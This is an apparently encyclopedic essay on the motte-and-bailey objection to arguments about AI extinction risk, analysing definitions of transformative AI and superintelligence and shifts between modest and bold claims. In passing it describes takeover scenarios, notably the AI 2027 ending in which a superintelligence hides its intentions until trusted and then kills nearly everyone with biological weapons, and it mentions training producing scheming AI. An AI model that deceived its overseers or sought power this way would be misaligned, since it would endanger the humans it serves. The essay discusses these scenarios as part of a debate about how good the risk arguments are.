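# The motte-and-bailey objection to AI risk arguments built on transformative AI

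## Transformative AI, superintelligence and the motte-and-bailey pattern

The motte-and-bailey objection is a criticism of some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction or disempowerment. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its future, whether or not it goes extinct. Critics say that writers on AI risk defend a modest claim, that AI will transform the economy, and then draw conclusions that hold only for an AI vastly more capable than any human. The name comes from a 2005 philosophy paper, which took it from a type of medieval castle.

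An invented example shows the pattern. At a public debate, a speaker argues that AI will probably wipe out humanity within a few decades, because a machine far cleverer than any person would pursue its own ends and nobody could stop it. A listener asks why anyone should expect such a machine. The speaker replies that this is hardly a fringe view, since AI already writes software, companies are investing heavily in it, and surely nobody in the room doubts that it will change the economy. The listener accepts this and sits down. The speaker goes back to extinction, and much of the audience leaves thinking the speaker has answered the objection, although the reply didn't address whether there will be a machine that nobody could stop.

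### Effect and ability

How far the speaker moved depends on what the words mean. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as, roughly, AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Since the definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed one, listing three kinds of system that he thought would probably qualify:

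- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a new technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages (as of 2016), unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology built around AI, if it became advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition

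Human-level AI can do roughly the intellectual tasks a person can do, though not necessarily better. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more common term and usually means much the same, though the exact threshold varies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level.

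Superintelligence is a much higher bar than transformative AI. Most of the literature uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. AlphaGo doesn't qualify, because it beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Genewein and colleagues require even more. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They stress that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

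Those two bars are far apart. A system that matched human experts in every domain without surpassing them would fall between the two, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are. So "human-level" describes a system's overall ability and doesn't imply that it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a human.

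The terms "human-level AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" describe what a machine can do, while "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world, so a system can meet one definition and miss another. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such an AI might be useless at most other things people do. He later coined the name PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to the field, his thesis is that such a system would be enough for explosive change even if it fell short of AGI.

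A superintelligence could also fail to count as transformative. In a footnote to his essay on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky concedes that an AGI, or even a superintelligence, could fall outside his detailed definition if it cost more than hiring people. He thought this discrepancy was minor because computing tends to get cheaper quickly. A laboratory might also build a very capable system and keep it to itself. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, then organisations use it, then society measurably changes. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. AI may well spread faster because software travels over existing networks, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will recur.

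Effect and ability can still be related. Karnofsky expected that an AI able to do most jobs would far surpass humans in some domains. But someone could accept the definition without accepting that prediction.

### Why "transformative AI" caught on

Open Philanthropy was choosing causes to fund, so it cared about how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and set aside the question of whether a machine might have humanlike consciousness. Karnofsky gave two reasons for wanting a broader term than "superintelligence" or "AGI". First, AI that changed the world without matching the human mind might bring different risks and benefits from a superintelligence, and still deserve attention. Second, his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years relied on there being many possible paths to it, some of which don't involve replicating most of what human brains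 do.

A broader definition makes it more likely that some form of transformative AI will arrive, but it makes a forecast of that arrival less informative about what the AI will be able to do. Karnofsky didn't present the forecast as an argument about danger, though. He left risk out of the essay and discussed it in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covered misuse and accidents. There he called much of his reasoning highly debatable and predicted that progress in AI would be good for the world on the whole.

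Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had a similar motive in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argued that "human-level AI" and "AGI" are poorly defined and don't capture what matters most for society, because AI could have enormous effects without humanlike abilities. They also complained that authors often don't make clear how big a change they mean, and that competing definitions add to the confusion. They proposed using "transformative" for changes on the scale of electricity and "radically transformative" for changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They thought one advantage of the smaller claim was that more scholars would accept it, since many think radical change is centuries away or impossible.

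It is fair to pick a claim that more people can accept. The problem arises when someone gets an audience to accept a change on the scale of electricity and then argues as if they had accepted something bigger.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the foundation's definition misunderstood it. They had heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a far smaller change. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, which changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He also called the foundation's view, that AI had a reasonable chance of doing something comparable within a few decades, "very contentious".

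The speaker's fallback in the debate, that AI will change the economy, is weaker than the claim that transformative AI is coming, and both are weaker than the claim that superintelligence is coming. The listener agreed only to the weakest of the three. A critic who treats transformative AI as a safe, unremarkable prediction is also mistaken, because in Karnofsky's sense of the term it is an extraordinary one.

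### Shackel's castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005) introduced the term "motte and bailey doctrine" in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, as part of an attack on postmodernist philosophy. In a motte-and-bailey castle, the motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. People prefer to live in the bailey, but they retreat to the tower when attackers press hard and return when the attackers give up.

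The bailey is the bold claim that a speaker wants to hold but can't easily defend. The motte is the modest claim that the speaker retreats to when challenged. A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims that survives because its defenders keep moving between the two. Shackel thought that diagnosing a doctrine this way was always fatal to it, because anyone familiar with the doctrine could then see that it depended on this "systematic vacillation".

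The simplest version of the motte-and-bailey pattern is what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, a slightly ambiguous statement with a trivially true reading that makes an exciting but false one seem plausible. His example is that anything constructed could be constructed differently. This is trivially true of beliefs and the meanings of words, which people do construct. The exciting reading, which Shackel considers false, is that people also construct truth and the world itself, so that both are arbitrary.

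A doctrine's motte can also come from redefining a word. The French philosopher Michel Foucault wrote that truth "is already power" and called for a new politics of truth. In the same pages he explained that by "truth" he meant a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced each "truth" in the passage with this explanation, and the claims that had seemed profound became rather mundane remarks about social institutions.

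The same substitution can be made in the debate speaker's argument. If "AI" means only "a technology that will change the economy", the argument for extinction risk becomes the claim that a technology that will change the economy would pursue its own ends and nobody could stop it. That doesn't follow from the definition, since steam engines changed the economy without pursuing ends of their own.

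The blogger Scott Alexander brought the idea to a much wider audience in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). One of his examples was already about AI. It describes people who feel certain that a "singularity" is coming because technology is bound to get very strange, but who otherwise use the word to mean an intelligence explosion, which takes far more evidence to predict.

### What kind of mistake it is

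Shackel pointed out in 2014 that a motte-and-bailey is, strictly, a doctrine, although people often call it a fallacy. A doctrine is a body of claims rather than an argument, so it can't be a fallacy, which is a bad argument. Believing both that AI will change the economy and that it will kill everyone involves no error of reasoning, however weak the grounds for one of those beliefs may be.

The doctrine makes certain fallacies easy to commit. The basic one is to offer reasons for the motte as if they supported the bailey. The speaker in the debate did this by answering a question about unstoppable machines with facts about software and investment.

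A little probability shows where the gap is. Write T for "AI transforms the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did" and E for "AI causes human extinction". Extinction would certainly be a transformation of that size, so E can't happen without T, and

P(E) = P(T) × P(E given T).

Suppose the evidence for T is excellent and P(T) is 90%. If P(E given T), the chance of extinction given transformative AI, is 1%, then P(E) is 0.9%. If it is 50%, then P(E) is 45%. Everything the speaker offered in reply is consistent with both results. Evidence for T raises the ceiling on P(E), but almost all of the disagreement about extinction is about P(E given T).

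The speaker could have filled the gap with a bridging premise, a stated claim that connects the weaker capability to the stronger one or directly to the conclusion. The singularity hypothesis, on which AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds humanity's, would connect human-level AI to superintelligence. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and power, could form part of an argument that a capable AI would be dangerous even if it were not superintelligent. Either thesis may be false, but once the speaker has stated it, the listener knows what to dispute.

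The pattern also differs from plain equivocation, which is using one word in two senses within an argument that needs a single sense. Here is an equivocation:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive within twenty years.
2. Transformative AI could overpower every human institution.
3. So AI that could overpower every human institution will probably arrive within twenty years.

Somebody might accept the first line because "transformative" means a large economic effect, and accept the second because they are picturing a superintelligence. The conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both. All of the damage happens inside one short argument, and it could easily be a single careless slip. A motte-and-bailey doctrine needs no ambiguous word. "AI will change the economy" and "AI will kill everyone" are plainly different sentences, and nobody confuses their meanings. What makes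 the pattern is the movement between them, out to the bold claim when nobody is objecting and back to the modest one when somebody is. (It gets harder to say who is at fault when one person asserts the bold claim and another defends the modest one, and people dispute whether the charge is then fair at all.)

Honestly weakening a claim is not a motte-and-bailey either. If the speaker had told the listener, "You're right, I can't defend the claim about extinction, only the one about the economy", and had kept to that for the rest of the evening, that would have been the right way to respond to a good objection. An honest retreat can look exactly like a dishonest one until we see what the speaker does afterwards, so a single retreat is weak evidence of a motte-and-bailey. A critic needs to show that the speaker went back to the bold claim, or kept drawing conclusions from it, without giving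 any new reason to believe it.

A critic who shows all this has shown only that the argument is bad, and its conclusion could still be true. The listener could fairly have told the room that the speaker had given no good reason to expect extinction. But the listener would have made a new mistake by saying that extinction was therefore unlikely, since someone else might have had a much better argument for it.

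## Finding out which version of the charge is being made

Critics who accuse writers on AI risk of a motte-and-bailey say that the writers defend one claim and then use another, but the critics disagree about what changes between the two. It might be how capable the AI is, how fast it arrives, how bad the outcome is, or what the writer wants people to do. An argument can make one of these shifts without making the other three, so anyone judging the charge has to find out which one the critic has in mind.

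### How capable the AI is

The speaker in the invented debate made this shift by replacing a machine that nobody could stop with software that changes the economy. The writer Venkatesh Rao made a more sweeping accusation in a Twitter thread, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021). Rao called AGI a "leap of faith that a series of mottes will converge to a bailey", and compared it to believing that better and better airplanes will eventually turn into a time machine. The mottes are fairly clearly the systems that engineers build, each a defensible improvement on the last, and the bailey is a machine with truly general intelligence.

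Rao's charge differs somewhat from Shackel's. Shackel's speaker switches between a defensible claim and an ambitious one, whereas Rao's believers expect a long enough series of defensible claims to lead to the ambitious one. That is an extrapolation, and a speaker who states it openly has supplied a bridging premise, even if the premise is false. Rao's complaint about goalposts is closer to Shackel's charge. Rao wrote that when a sceptic objects that the latest system still isn't generally intelligent, believers accuse the sceptic of moving the goalposts, as if the sceptic lacked vision. That reply doesn't answer the objection if nobody has shown that the latest system's achievements were steps towards general intelligence. But Rao gave no example of anyone replying this way.

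Rao also thought the bailey was ill-defined, and said that even humans aren't general intelligences. A universal Turing machine, the theoretical model of a computer, is general in an exact sense, because it can carry out any computation that any such machine can. Rao's point was that nobody has an equally clean notion of general intelligence, so nobody can borrow the computer's generality for it. (Much of the rest of the thread blames the worry about superintelligence on clever people who overrate cleverness. That is a claim about motives and has no bearing on whether an argument shifts.)

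The airplane comparison no longer fits well, because AI models have become better at unrelated tasks and faster airplanes never did. Alexander (2026) points out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. That is evidence for some kind of generality, but much weaker evidence for superintelligence, which is what the capability version of the charge applies to.

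Alexander was answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had complained that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow from animals to people to AI and on to "perfect omniscience". Alexander replied that the argument doesn't depend on omniscience, only on the claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. So they agree that "smarter than humans" and "omniscient" are different claims, but disagree about which one the argument uses. Pinker has a good case if some later step of Alexander's argument works only for an omniscient machine, but otherwise he has objected to a claim that Alexander doesn't need.

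A vague word could hide the difference. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, asks "Smarter at what?" and calls superintelligence a "package-deal", Rand's term for a label that bundles unlike things together. That is a fair question to put to Alexander, but it doesn't show that he changed his answer partway through.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher sympathetic to work on AI risk, had raised a more careful version of this worry years before. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) examined the published arguments that an accident with advanced AI could derail civilisation. Most came from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and they tended to involve the same scenario. One system makes a massive jump and becomes far more capable than any other system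 or any person. Its designers give it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it pursues the goal in ways they never intended and can't stop.

Garfinkel complained that these arguments relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts", such as optimisation power and general intelligence, and on toy examples that were hard to connect to anything realistic. He doubted that a single system would make such a jump. He also thought the arguments had the order of events backwards, since machine-learning researchers usually choose the goal or feedback first, and the system gradually becomes capable under that feedback. And he wasn't convinced that human preferences were too subtle for a machine to learn, since machines had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can specify precisely either.

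Garfinkel doesn't accuse anyone of retreating to a safer claim, but his complaint shows where a shift in capability could go unnoticed. "General intelligence" can cover anything from a competent office worker to Bostrom's superintelligence, and the sudden jump is what connects the two. When a writer states the jump, Garfinkel's objection is that the connection looks weak. The shift occurs when a writer leaves the jump out and relies on the phrase's broad meaning instead. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, interviewed him about the same arguments at much greater length, including the "brain in a box" picture of a single dominant system and what follows if progress is smooth instead.

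The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made a similar-sounding objection, but his charge is that the arguments contradict themselves. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public statements about AI risk into premises and conclusions, reconstructs his objection as the claim that proponents imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail it. To answer Andreessen, a proponent has to explain how great ability can go together with a badly chosen goal, whereas answering Rao requires explaining why ability will keep growing.

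According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), the word "ultraintelligence" has largely disappeared from serious AI research, and technical writers now prefer terms such as "frontier AI" and "transformative AI". The paper presents this change as a turn towards measurable capabilities and tractable risks, though a suspicious reader might see a whole field moving into the motte. But a researcher who gave up the old claim along with the old word has retreated honestly. Magnus Vinding's criticism of how people define transformative AI and David Thorstad's discussion of a "weak" singularity hypothesis are closely related to this version of the charge.

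### How fast it arrives

"Takeoff" means the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects a comparatively gradual takeoff, defines a "slow" one as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, as Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown at about 3% a year, which doubles output in a little over two decades, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

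A user of the forum LessWrong posted a meme accusing Yudkowsky's side of the debate, which expects a fast takeoff, of a motte-and-bailey. A commenter restated the two claims. The bailey is that AI will go very quickly from harmless to powerful enough to take over the world with advanced technology. The motte is that AI won't transform the economy before it takes over, because regulation will hold it back.

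Another commenter asked for an example of somebody making that move. Someone replied that they had the impression the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, had done so in its 2021 conversations with other researchers. In those conversations Nate Soares, also of MIRI, tried to restate Yudkowsky's view as confidence that there would be no long "half-capable" period between shallow pattern-matching and dangerous planning. Yudkowsky said elsewhere in them that his models did allow weird, half-able AGIs to affect the world for an extended time. He also expected world output to stay on trend until the end came abruptly, partly because entrepreneurs would find it easier to sell AI companions than to get AI into heavily regulated work such as building houses.

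This is weak evidence for the charge. A prediction about how intelligence works is very different from one about building regulations, and the second is easier to believe. But Yudkowsky distinguished between what his models implied and what was merely consistent with them, and people who shift between claims without noticing don't usually do that.

The commenter who restated the claims also suggested a way to reconcile them. Perhaps one is an unconditional forecast and the other is conditional: a fast takeoff is what we should expect, and if it doesn't happen, regulation will still keep AI from transforming the economy before it takes over. Nothing stops a person from believing both. Some invented numbers show what each of them can support. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a fast takeoff, which would leave no time for an economic boom. In the remaining 20% of cases, this person sees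 a 70% chance that regulation prevents a boom before a takeover. The overall chance of no boom is then

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94.

If we learned that no boom was coming, the chance of a fast takeoff would rise only from 80% to 0.8 / 0.94, or about 85%. Regulation is a reason for the 70%, but the 80% needs its own reasons. The stronger the case about regulation, the less we could learn about takeoff from the absence of a boom, because we would expect no boom either way. So the charge applies to anyone who defends the 80% by citing regulations such as building permits, but not to someone who gives separate grounds for each forecast.

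Daniel Kokotajlo made this part of the case openly. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argued that economic growth is overrated as a measure of AI progress and that a takeover could come before growth accelerates. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Such software could already exist while growth stayed flat, because people might not be using it that widely. So a person who says that transformative AI is coming soon and that the economy may show no sign of it hasn't necessarily switched definitions.

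### How bad the outcome is

In another LessWrong commenter's version of the charge, the modest claim is that advanced AI could be risky, and the bold claim is that doom is likely. The commenter accepted the modest claim and thought it needed little evidence, like the claim that aliens or large-scale human cloning could be dangerous. But many advocates, the commenter said, support the bold claim with technical arguments about how training could produce scheming AI. If their belief doesn't really depend on those arguments, critics are wasting their time refuting them.

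Somebody answered that "technical" was the wrong test. If a person warns of a flood, knowing where the water is coming from and what the local land is like matters much more than understanding hydrodynamics. That may be right about evidence, but "doom is likely" doesn't follow from "could be dangerous".

Two things change in that gap, the size of the harm and its probability, and it helps to take them separately. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity somewhere between one in five and one in three. Alexander therefore doesn't hold the bailey as the commenter phrased it, since extinction on those numbers is less likely than not. He obviously doesn't hold the motte either. A critic who offers only "might be risky" and "probably doomed" has left out a position that a prominent proponent actually takes. (Disempowerment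 without extinction would be another such position.)

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepted that the dangers of AI are real but called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser that uses human bodies as raw material. His later essay opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved the problem of controlling it, then cures most diseases and ends poverty. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

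Pinker argues that the bold claim, that AI may well exterminate us, is wrong. A motte-and-bailey charge would instead accuse its defenders of retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that AI has dangers worth guarding against. Alexander's position may be wrong, but he defends the bold claim openly. He has published an estimate of the probability of extinction, helped to write a scenario of it and challenged Pinker to debate the matter in public.

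The word "safety" may itself cause some of the confusion. Torres (2026) argues in *AI Safety, Explained* that the term doesn't mean what the public thinks it means, and observes that it sounds like something everybody wants. People who support AI safety because they want reliable products may find that they have endorsed a campaign about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical study of what sceptics say in the media, finds that the debate is similarly full of ambiguous terms, with "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" used interchangeably. If those words are interchangeable, evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a long blackout, can be mistaken for evidence that it could end civilisation.

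The same paper reconstructs a sceptical argument that depends on distinguishing serious harm from existential harm. According to this argument, the serious risks of current and near-future AI come from human recklessness, complacency and misuse, and don't require superintelligence or AGI. Merely serious harm is therefore more likely than existential harm, and deserves attention sooner. Someone can accept the premise about recklessness, and so agree that AI poses a real danger, without accepting any claim about a takeover.

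### What people should do about it

In the last version of the charge, the reason given for acting changes during the argument, while the AI's capability, speed and danger can stay the same.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described the objection in a discussion under Sam Clarke's forum post *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*. Longtermists think that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and Clarke wanted them to be clearer about which case for working on AI they were making. A highly general argument is that transformative AI may plausibly arrive this century and, if it does, will probably be one of our best chances to shape the long-term future for the better. A highly specific argument starts from the same premise, but its conclusion depends on things going wrong in a particular way that would lose most of the value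 of the future. Clarke thought the best available case was fairly general, and regretted that introductory material usually led with something narrower, such as a misaligned superintelligence that improves itself.

Shah agreed that the general argument was more likely to be correct, but objected that it was of very little help in solving the problem. For example, because we know that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth, we can emit less of them or take them out of the air, but we couldn't work out either step from knowing only that human activity has probably messed up the climate. Clarke replied that introductions could first explain why people should care, then turn to what they should do.

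Shah answered with a short dialogue. Alice, a safety researcher, tells Bob that AGI has a decent chance of arriving within a century and would have a huge impact, so dealing with it now is really important. Bob is persuaded, and says we should make sure that AGI doesn't discriminate against people of colour and that armies don't use it, because if one did, every nation would have to follow and wars would become far more devastating. Alice is glad he agrees. When Bob asks what he can do, she tells him to work on learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgements, so that AGIs don't pursue goals nobody intended, and he does.

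Shah thought that Alice had tricked Bob. Given what convinced Bob, he should perhaps be campaigning against military AI. Shah said this felt very similar to a motte-and-bailey. The motte is that AI will matter enormously, so people should try to influence how it goes. The bailey is that Bob ought to work on learning from human feedback. Shah thought it was more accurate to say that Alice had explained why Bob should care about one thing and what to do about another, without noticing that they were different.

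Everything Alice says could be true, and "AGI" means the same thing throughout. She goes wrong when she says she's glad that Bob agrees, because he has just told her that he is worried about something else. She could have repaired the argument by adding the premise that AGIs might well pursue unintended goals with terrible results, and giving some reason to believe it. Bob could then have decided whether that worried him more than the wars did.

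Clarke agreed that people convinced by a specific argument should work on the problem it describes, and shouldn't drop it for whatever somebody else says needs doing. But Clarke had meant an introduction too general to point clearly to any intervention. Clarke thought it would be fine to persuade people that way, as long as they then thought hard about what would actually go wrong and how to prevent it, and asked whether Shah still disagreed. "I agree with that", Shah wrote, adding that he had meant the same thing when he said earlier that general arguments can motivate people to find specific ones.

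By the end they agreed on the principle that a general argument can get someone interested, but a specific one has to justify the work. They didn't settle which kind introductory courses should lead with. Shah had said he would mostly use specific arguments, because he wanted people to solve the problem, while Clarke had wanted general ones for newcomers who weren't yet convinced. Another participant doubted that anyone could yet make highly specific arguments with much confidence, since few people had worked out scenarios in detail and those few disagreed. If that's right, following the principle could leave a newcomer like Bob motivated but with little to do except research.

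Garfinkel had found a similar gap one step earlier, in the case for working on AI at all. He called the intuitive version of that case the "AI is a big deal" argument: the far future matters most, technology will change it enormously, and AI looks likely to change it more than most technologies. He thought much of this was right, but it didn't follow that people should work on AI, because they may be unable to influence how a big change turns out. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today probably couldn't have done much about it, and the same goes for people in the early days of electricity or the wheel. Garfinkel was still fairly optimistic about working on AI safety and governance, because he saw plausible ways to help and very few people trying. But he wanted people who make the case for AI work to argue separately that the work can affect the outcome.

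*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shows how much the choice of claim affects the choice of action. Buterin describes two schools of thought. One expects AI, for now, to be a revolution about as big as the industrial revolution or the internet. The natural reaction to that, he writes, is to want all of humanity to share it, so that a small group in one country can't decide who gets what. The other thinks superintelligent AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and the natural reaction to that is horror that people who believe it are still building such AI. An activist who persuaded a crowd that AI would be as big as the industrial revolution, and then asked it to shut down the laboratories, would be doing what Alice did to Bob.

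### Where people make the charge

The words "motte" and "bailey" have been applied to arguments about AI mostly in informal writing. Rao made the charge in a Twitter thread, the fast-takeoff version was a forum meme, and the complaint about doom and Shah's remark to Clarke were both forum comments. Alexander's 2014 example about the singularity appeared on a blog. No book or academic paper seems to have developed the charge under that name, and the closest scholarly work seems to be the philosophical study of sceptical arguments. Garfinkel made the most substantial related criticisms in a talk and an interview, where he objected to particular steps in particular arguments.

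Critics in 2025 and 2026 have mostly attacked the bold claim directly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), accept that AI may be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were, but reject the picture of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the harm on reckless experiments by laboratories that pursue superintelligence. These writers accept the modest claim, or something near it, and argue that the bold one is false, so they don't need to show that anyone moves between the two.

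Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, come closer to the old complaint. Critics had told them that their work at the company Mechanize would destroy the world. They wanted to answer, but found no standard argument and "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". A forum reader replied that they could have read several texts and answered the best argument in them. Their frustration is understandable, since a critic who refutes one argument may immediately be told that the real one is somewhere else. But if Buterin is right that two schools exist, a critic who treats them as one opponent will think that opponent keeps switching between the modest claim and the bold one, even if no one in either school has changed position.

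## How to test an argument for the shift

A reader who suspects that an argument about AI risk uses more capability than its author has defended can check it in five steps:

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion as separate sentences.
2. Beside each premise, note how capable an AI it assumes.
3. Replace every one of those levels with the weakest level the author has defended, and see whether the conclusion still follows.
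4. If it doesn't, look for a bridging premise and for any evidence the author gives for it.
5. Find out whether the author retreated when somebody challenged the bold claim, and whether the author later went back to it.

Few authors number their premises or say how capable an AI each one requires. Grace (2022) does much of this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the case for existential risk in steps before attacking it. The first step is the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. A footnote defines "superhuman" here as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. That is a much lower bar than superintelligence, so a reader who misses the footnote could easily test the wrong argument.

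The third step is the least obvious, so here is an invented argument to try it on:

1. Within twenty years there will probably be an AI that can do most people's jobs.
2. An AI that can outthink everyone who opposes it will get what it wants.
3. Nobody knows how to make an AI want what people want.
4. So within twenty years an AI will probably get its way against our wishes.

Line 1 assumes human-level AI, line 2 assumes something like superintelligence, and line 3 applies to any AI that has goals. If the author has given evidence only for human-level AI, line 2 becomes "An AI that can do most people's jobs will get what it wants". The argument is now more consistent, because every line is about the same AI, but line 2 has lost its support. A machine that does an accountant's work as well as an accountant won't necessarily win every conflict with people. To pass the test, the conclusion therefore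 has to follow from premises that the author has given some reason to believe. Otherwise every argument would pass, since anyone can make an argument consistent by asserting something unsupported.

The author could reply that an AI able to do most jobs could also do AI research, and would soon build the AI that outthinks everyone. The author could also say that millions of copies of a merely competent AI could together overpower us. Either reply would supply a bridging premise, which would need its own evidence.

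The procedure also works for the other versions of the charge, with speed, harm or the recommended action in place of capability.

### Four verdicts

The test can end in four ways:

- constant: every premise assumes the same level of capability
- bridged: the premises assume different levels, and the author states and defends a premise that connects them
- gapped: the premises assume different levels, and the connecting premise is missing
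- shifting: the author makes the stronger claim, retreats to the weaker one under challenge, and later returns to the stronger one without any new reason

Bridged and constant arguments can both be wrong, because the reasons given for their premises may be bad. If an author asserts a bridging premise without supporting it, the argument is still gapped, though readers can at least see where the problem is.

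A reader can find a gap in an argument on the page without knowing who wrote it, and anyone can repair the gap by adding the missing premise and some evidence. Shifting is a fault in the arguer's conduct rather than in the argument. It takes place over time, so no single passage can show it, and nobody else can repair it by improving the argument.

Showing that someone shifted between claims takes more evidence than showing that they left out a premise. A retreat to the weaker claim may be honest, so a critic also has to show that the same person later returned to the stronger one, and check that they hadn't learned something new in between or answered a different question. Shifting is also a more serious charge, because someone who leaves out a premise may have thought it too obvious to mention, whereas someone who shifts is being evasive, or at least careless after a warning.

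Even a large survey of texts can find only gaps in arguments. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for unstated assumptions. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, and they found many bold claims with little support. If they're right, gaps are common in the academic literature. But they excluded the books and blog posts that, they acknowledge, dominate this debate. They also couldn't detect shifting, because they didn't track how writers responded when challenged.

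### What a missing step does to the numbers

Suppose someone gives transformative AI a probability of 0.6. If it arrives, there is a 0.5 chance that some AI becomes overwhelmingly capable, meaning that people couldn't stop it if they tried. If that happens too, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2. The probability of reaching catastrophe this way is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06.

An author who leaves out the middle step gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which is twice as much. Neither of the remaining numbers is wrong. The mistake is to take 0.2, an estimate for AI that nobody could stop, and apply it to all transformative AI. (The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI multiplies a longer chain of probabilities in the same way.)

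The size of the error depends on the missing probability, so finding a gap isn't enough to establish how large the error is. If the middle probability were 0.9, leaving it out would make the answer only a ninth higher than the correct one, but if it were 0.1, the answer would be ten times the correct one.

The total risk is higher than 0.06, because a catastrophe could also happen without overwhelming capability. For example, people might use a weaker AI to make weapons. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.04 when AI is transformative but not overwhelming, this adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.012, for a total of 0.072. The author's 0.12 would be correct only if that chance were also 0.2, which would mean that AI people could stop was just as dangerous as AI they couldn't. Somebody might believe this, but it is a bridging premise that the author has to state.

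### Two senses of "intelligence"

In the journal *Ratio*, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, did something close to the first four steps with what they call the standard argument for existential risk from AI. They reconstructed it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
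3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They call line 1 the singularity claim. Line 2 is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The argument needs something like this thesis because a superintelligence bound to have good goals would presumably be no threat.

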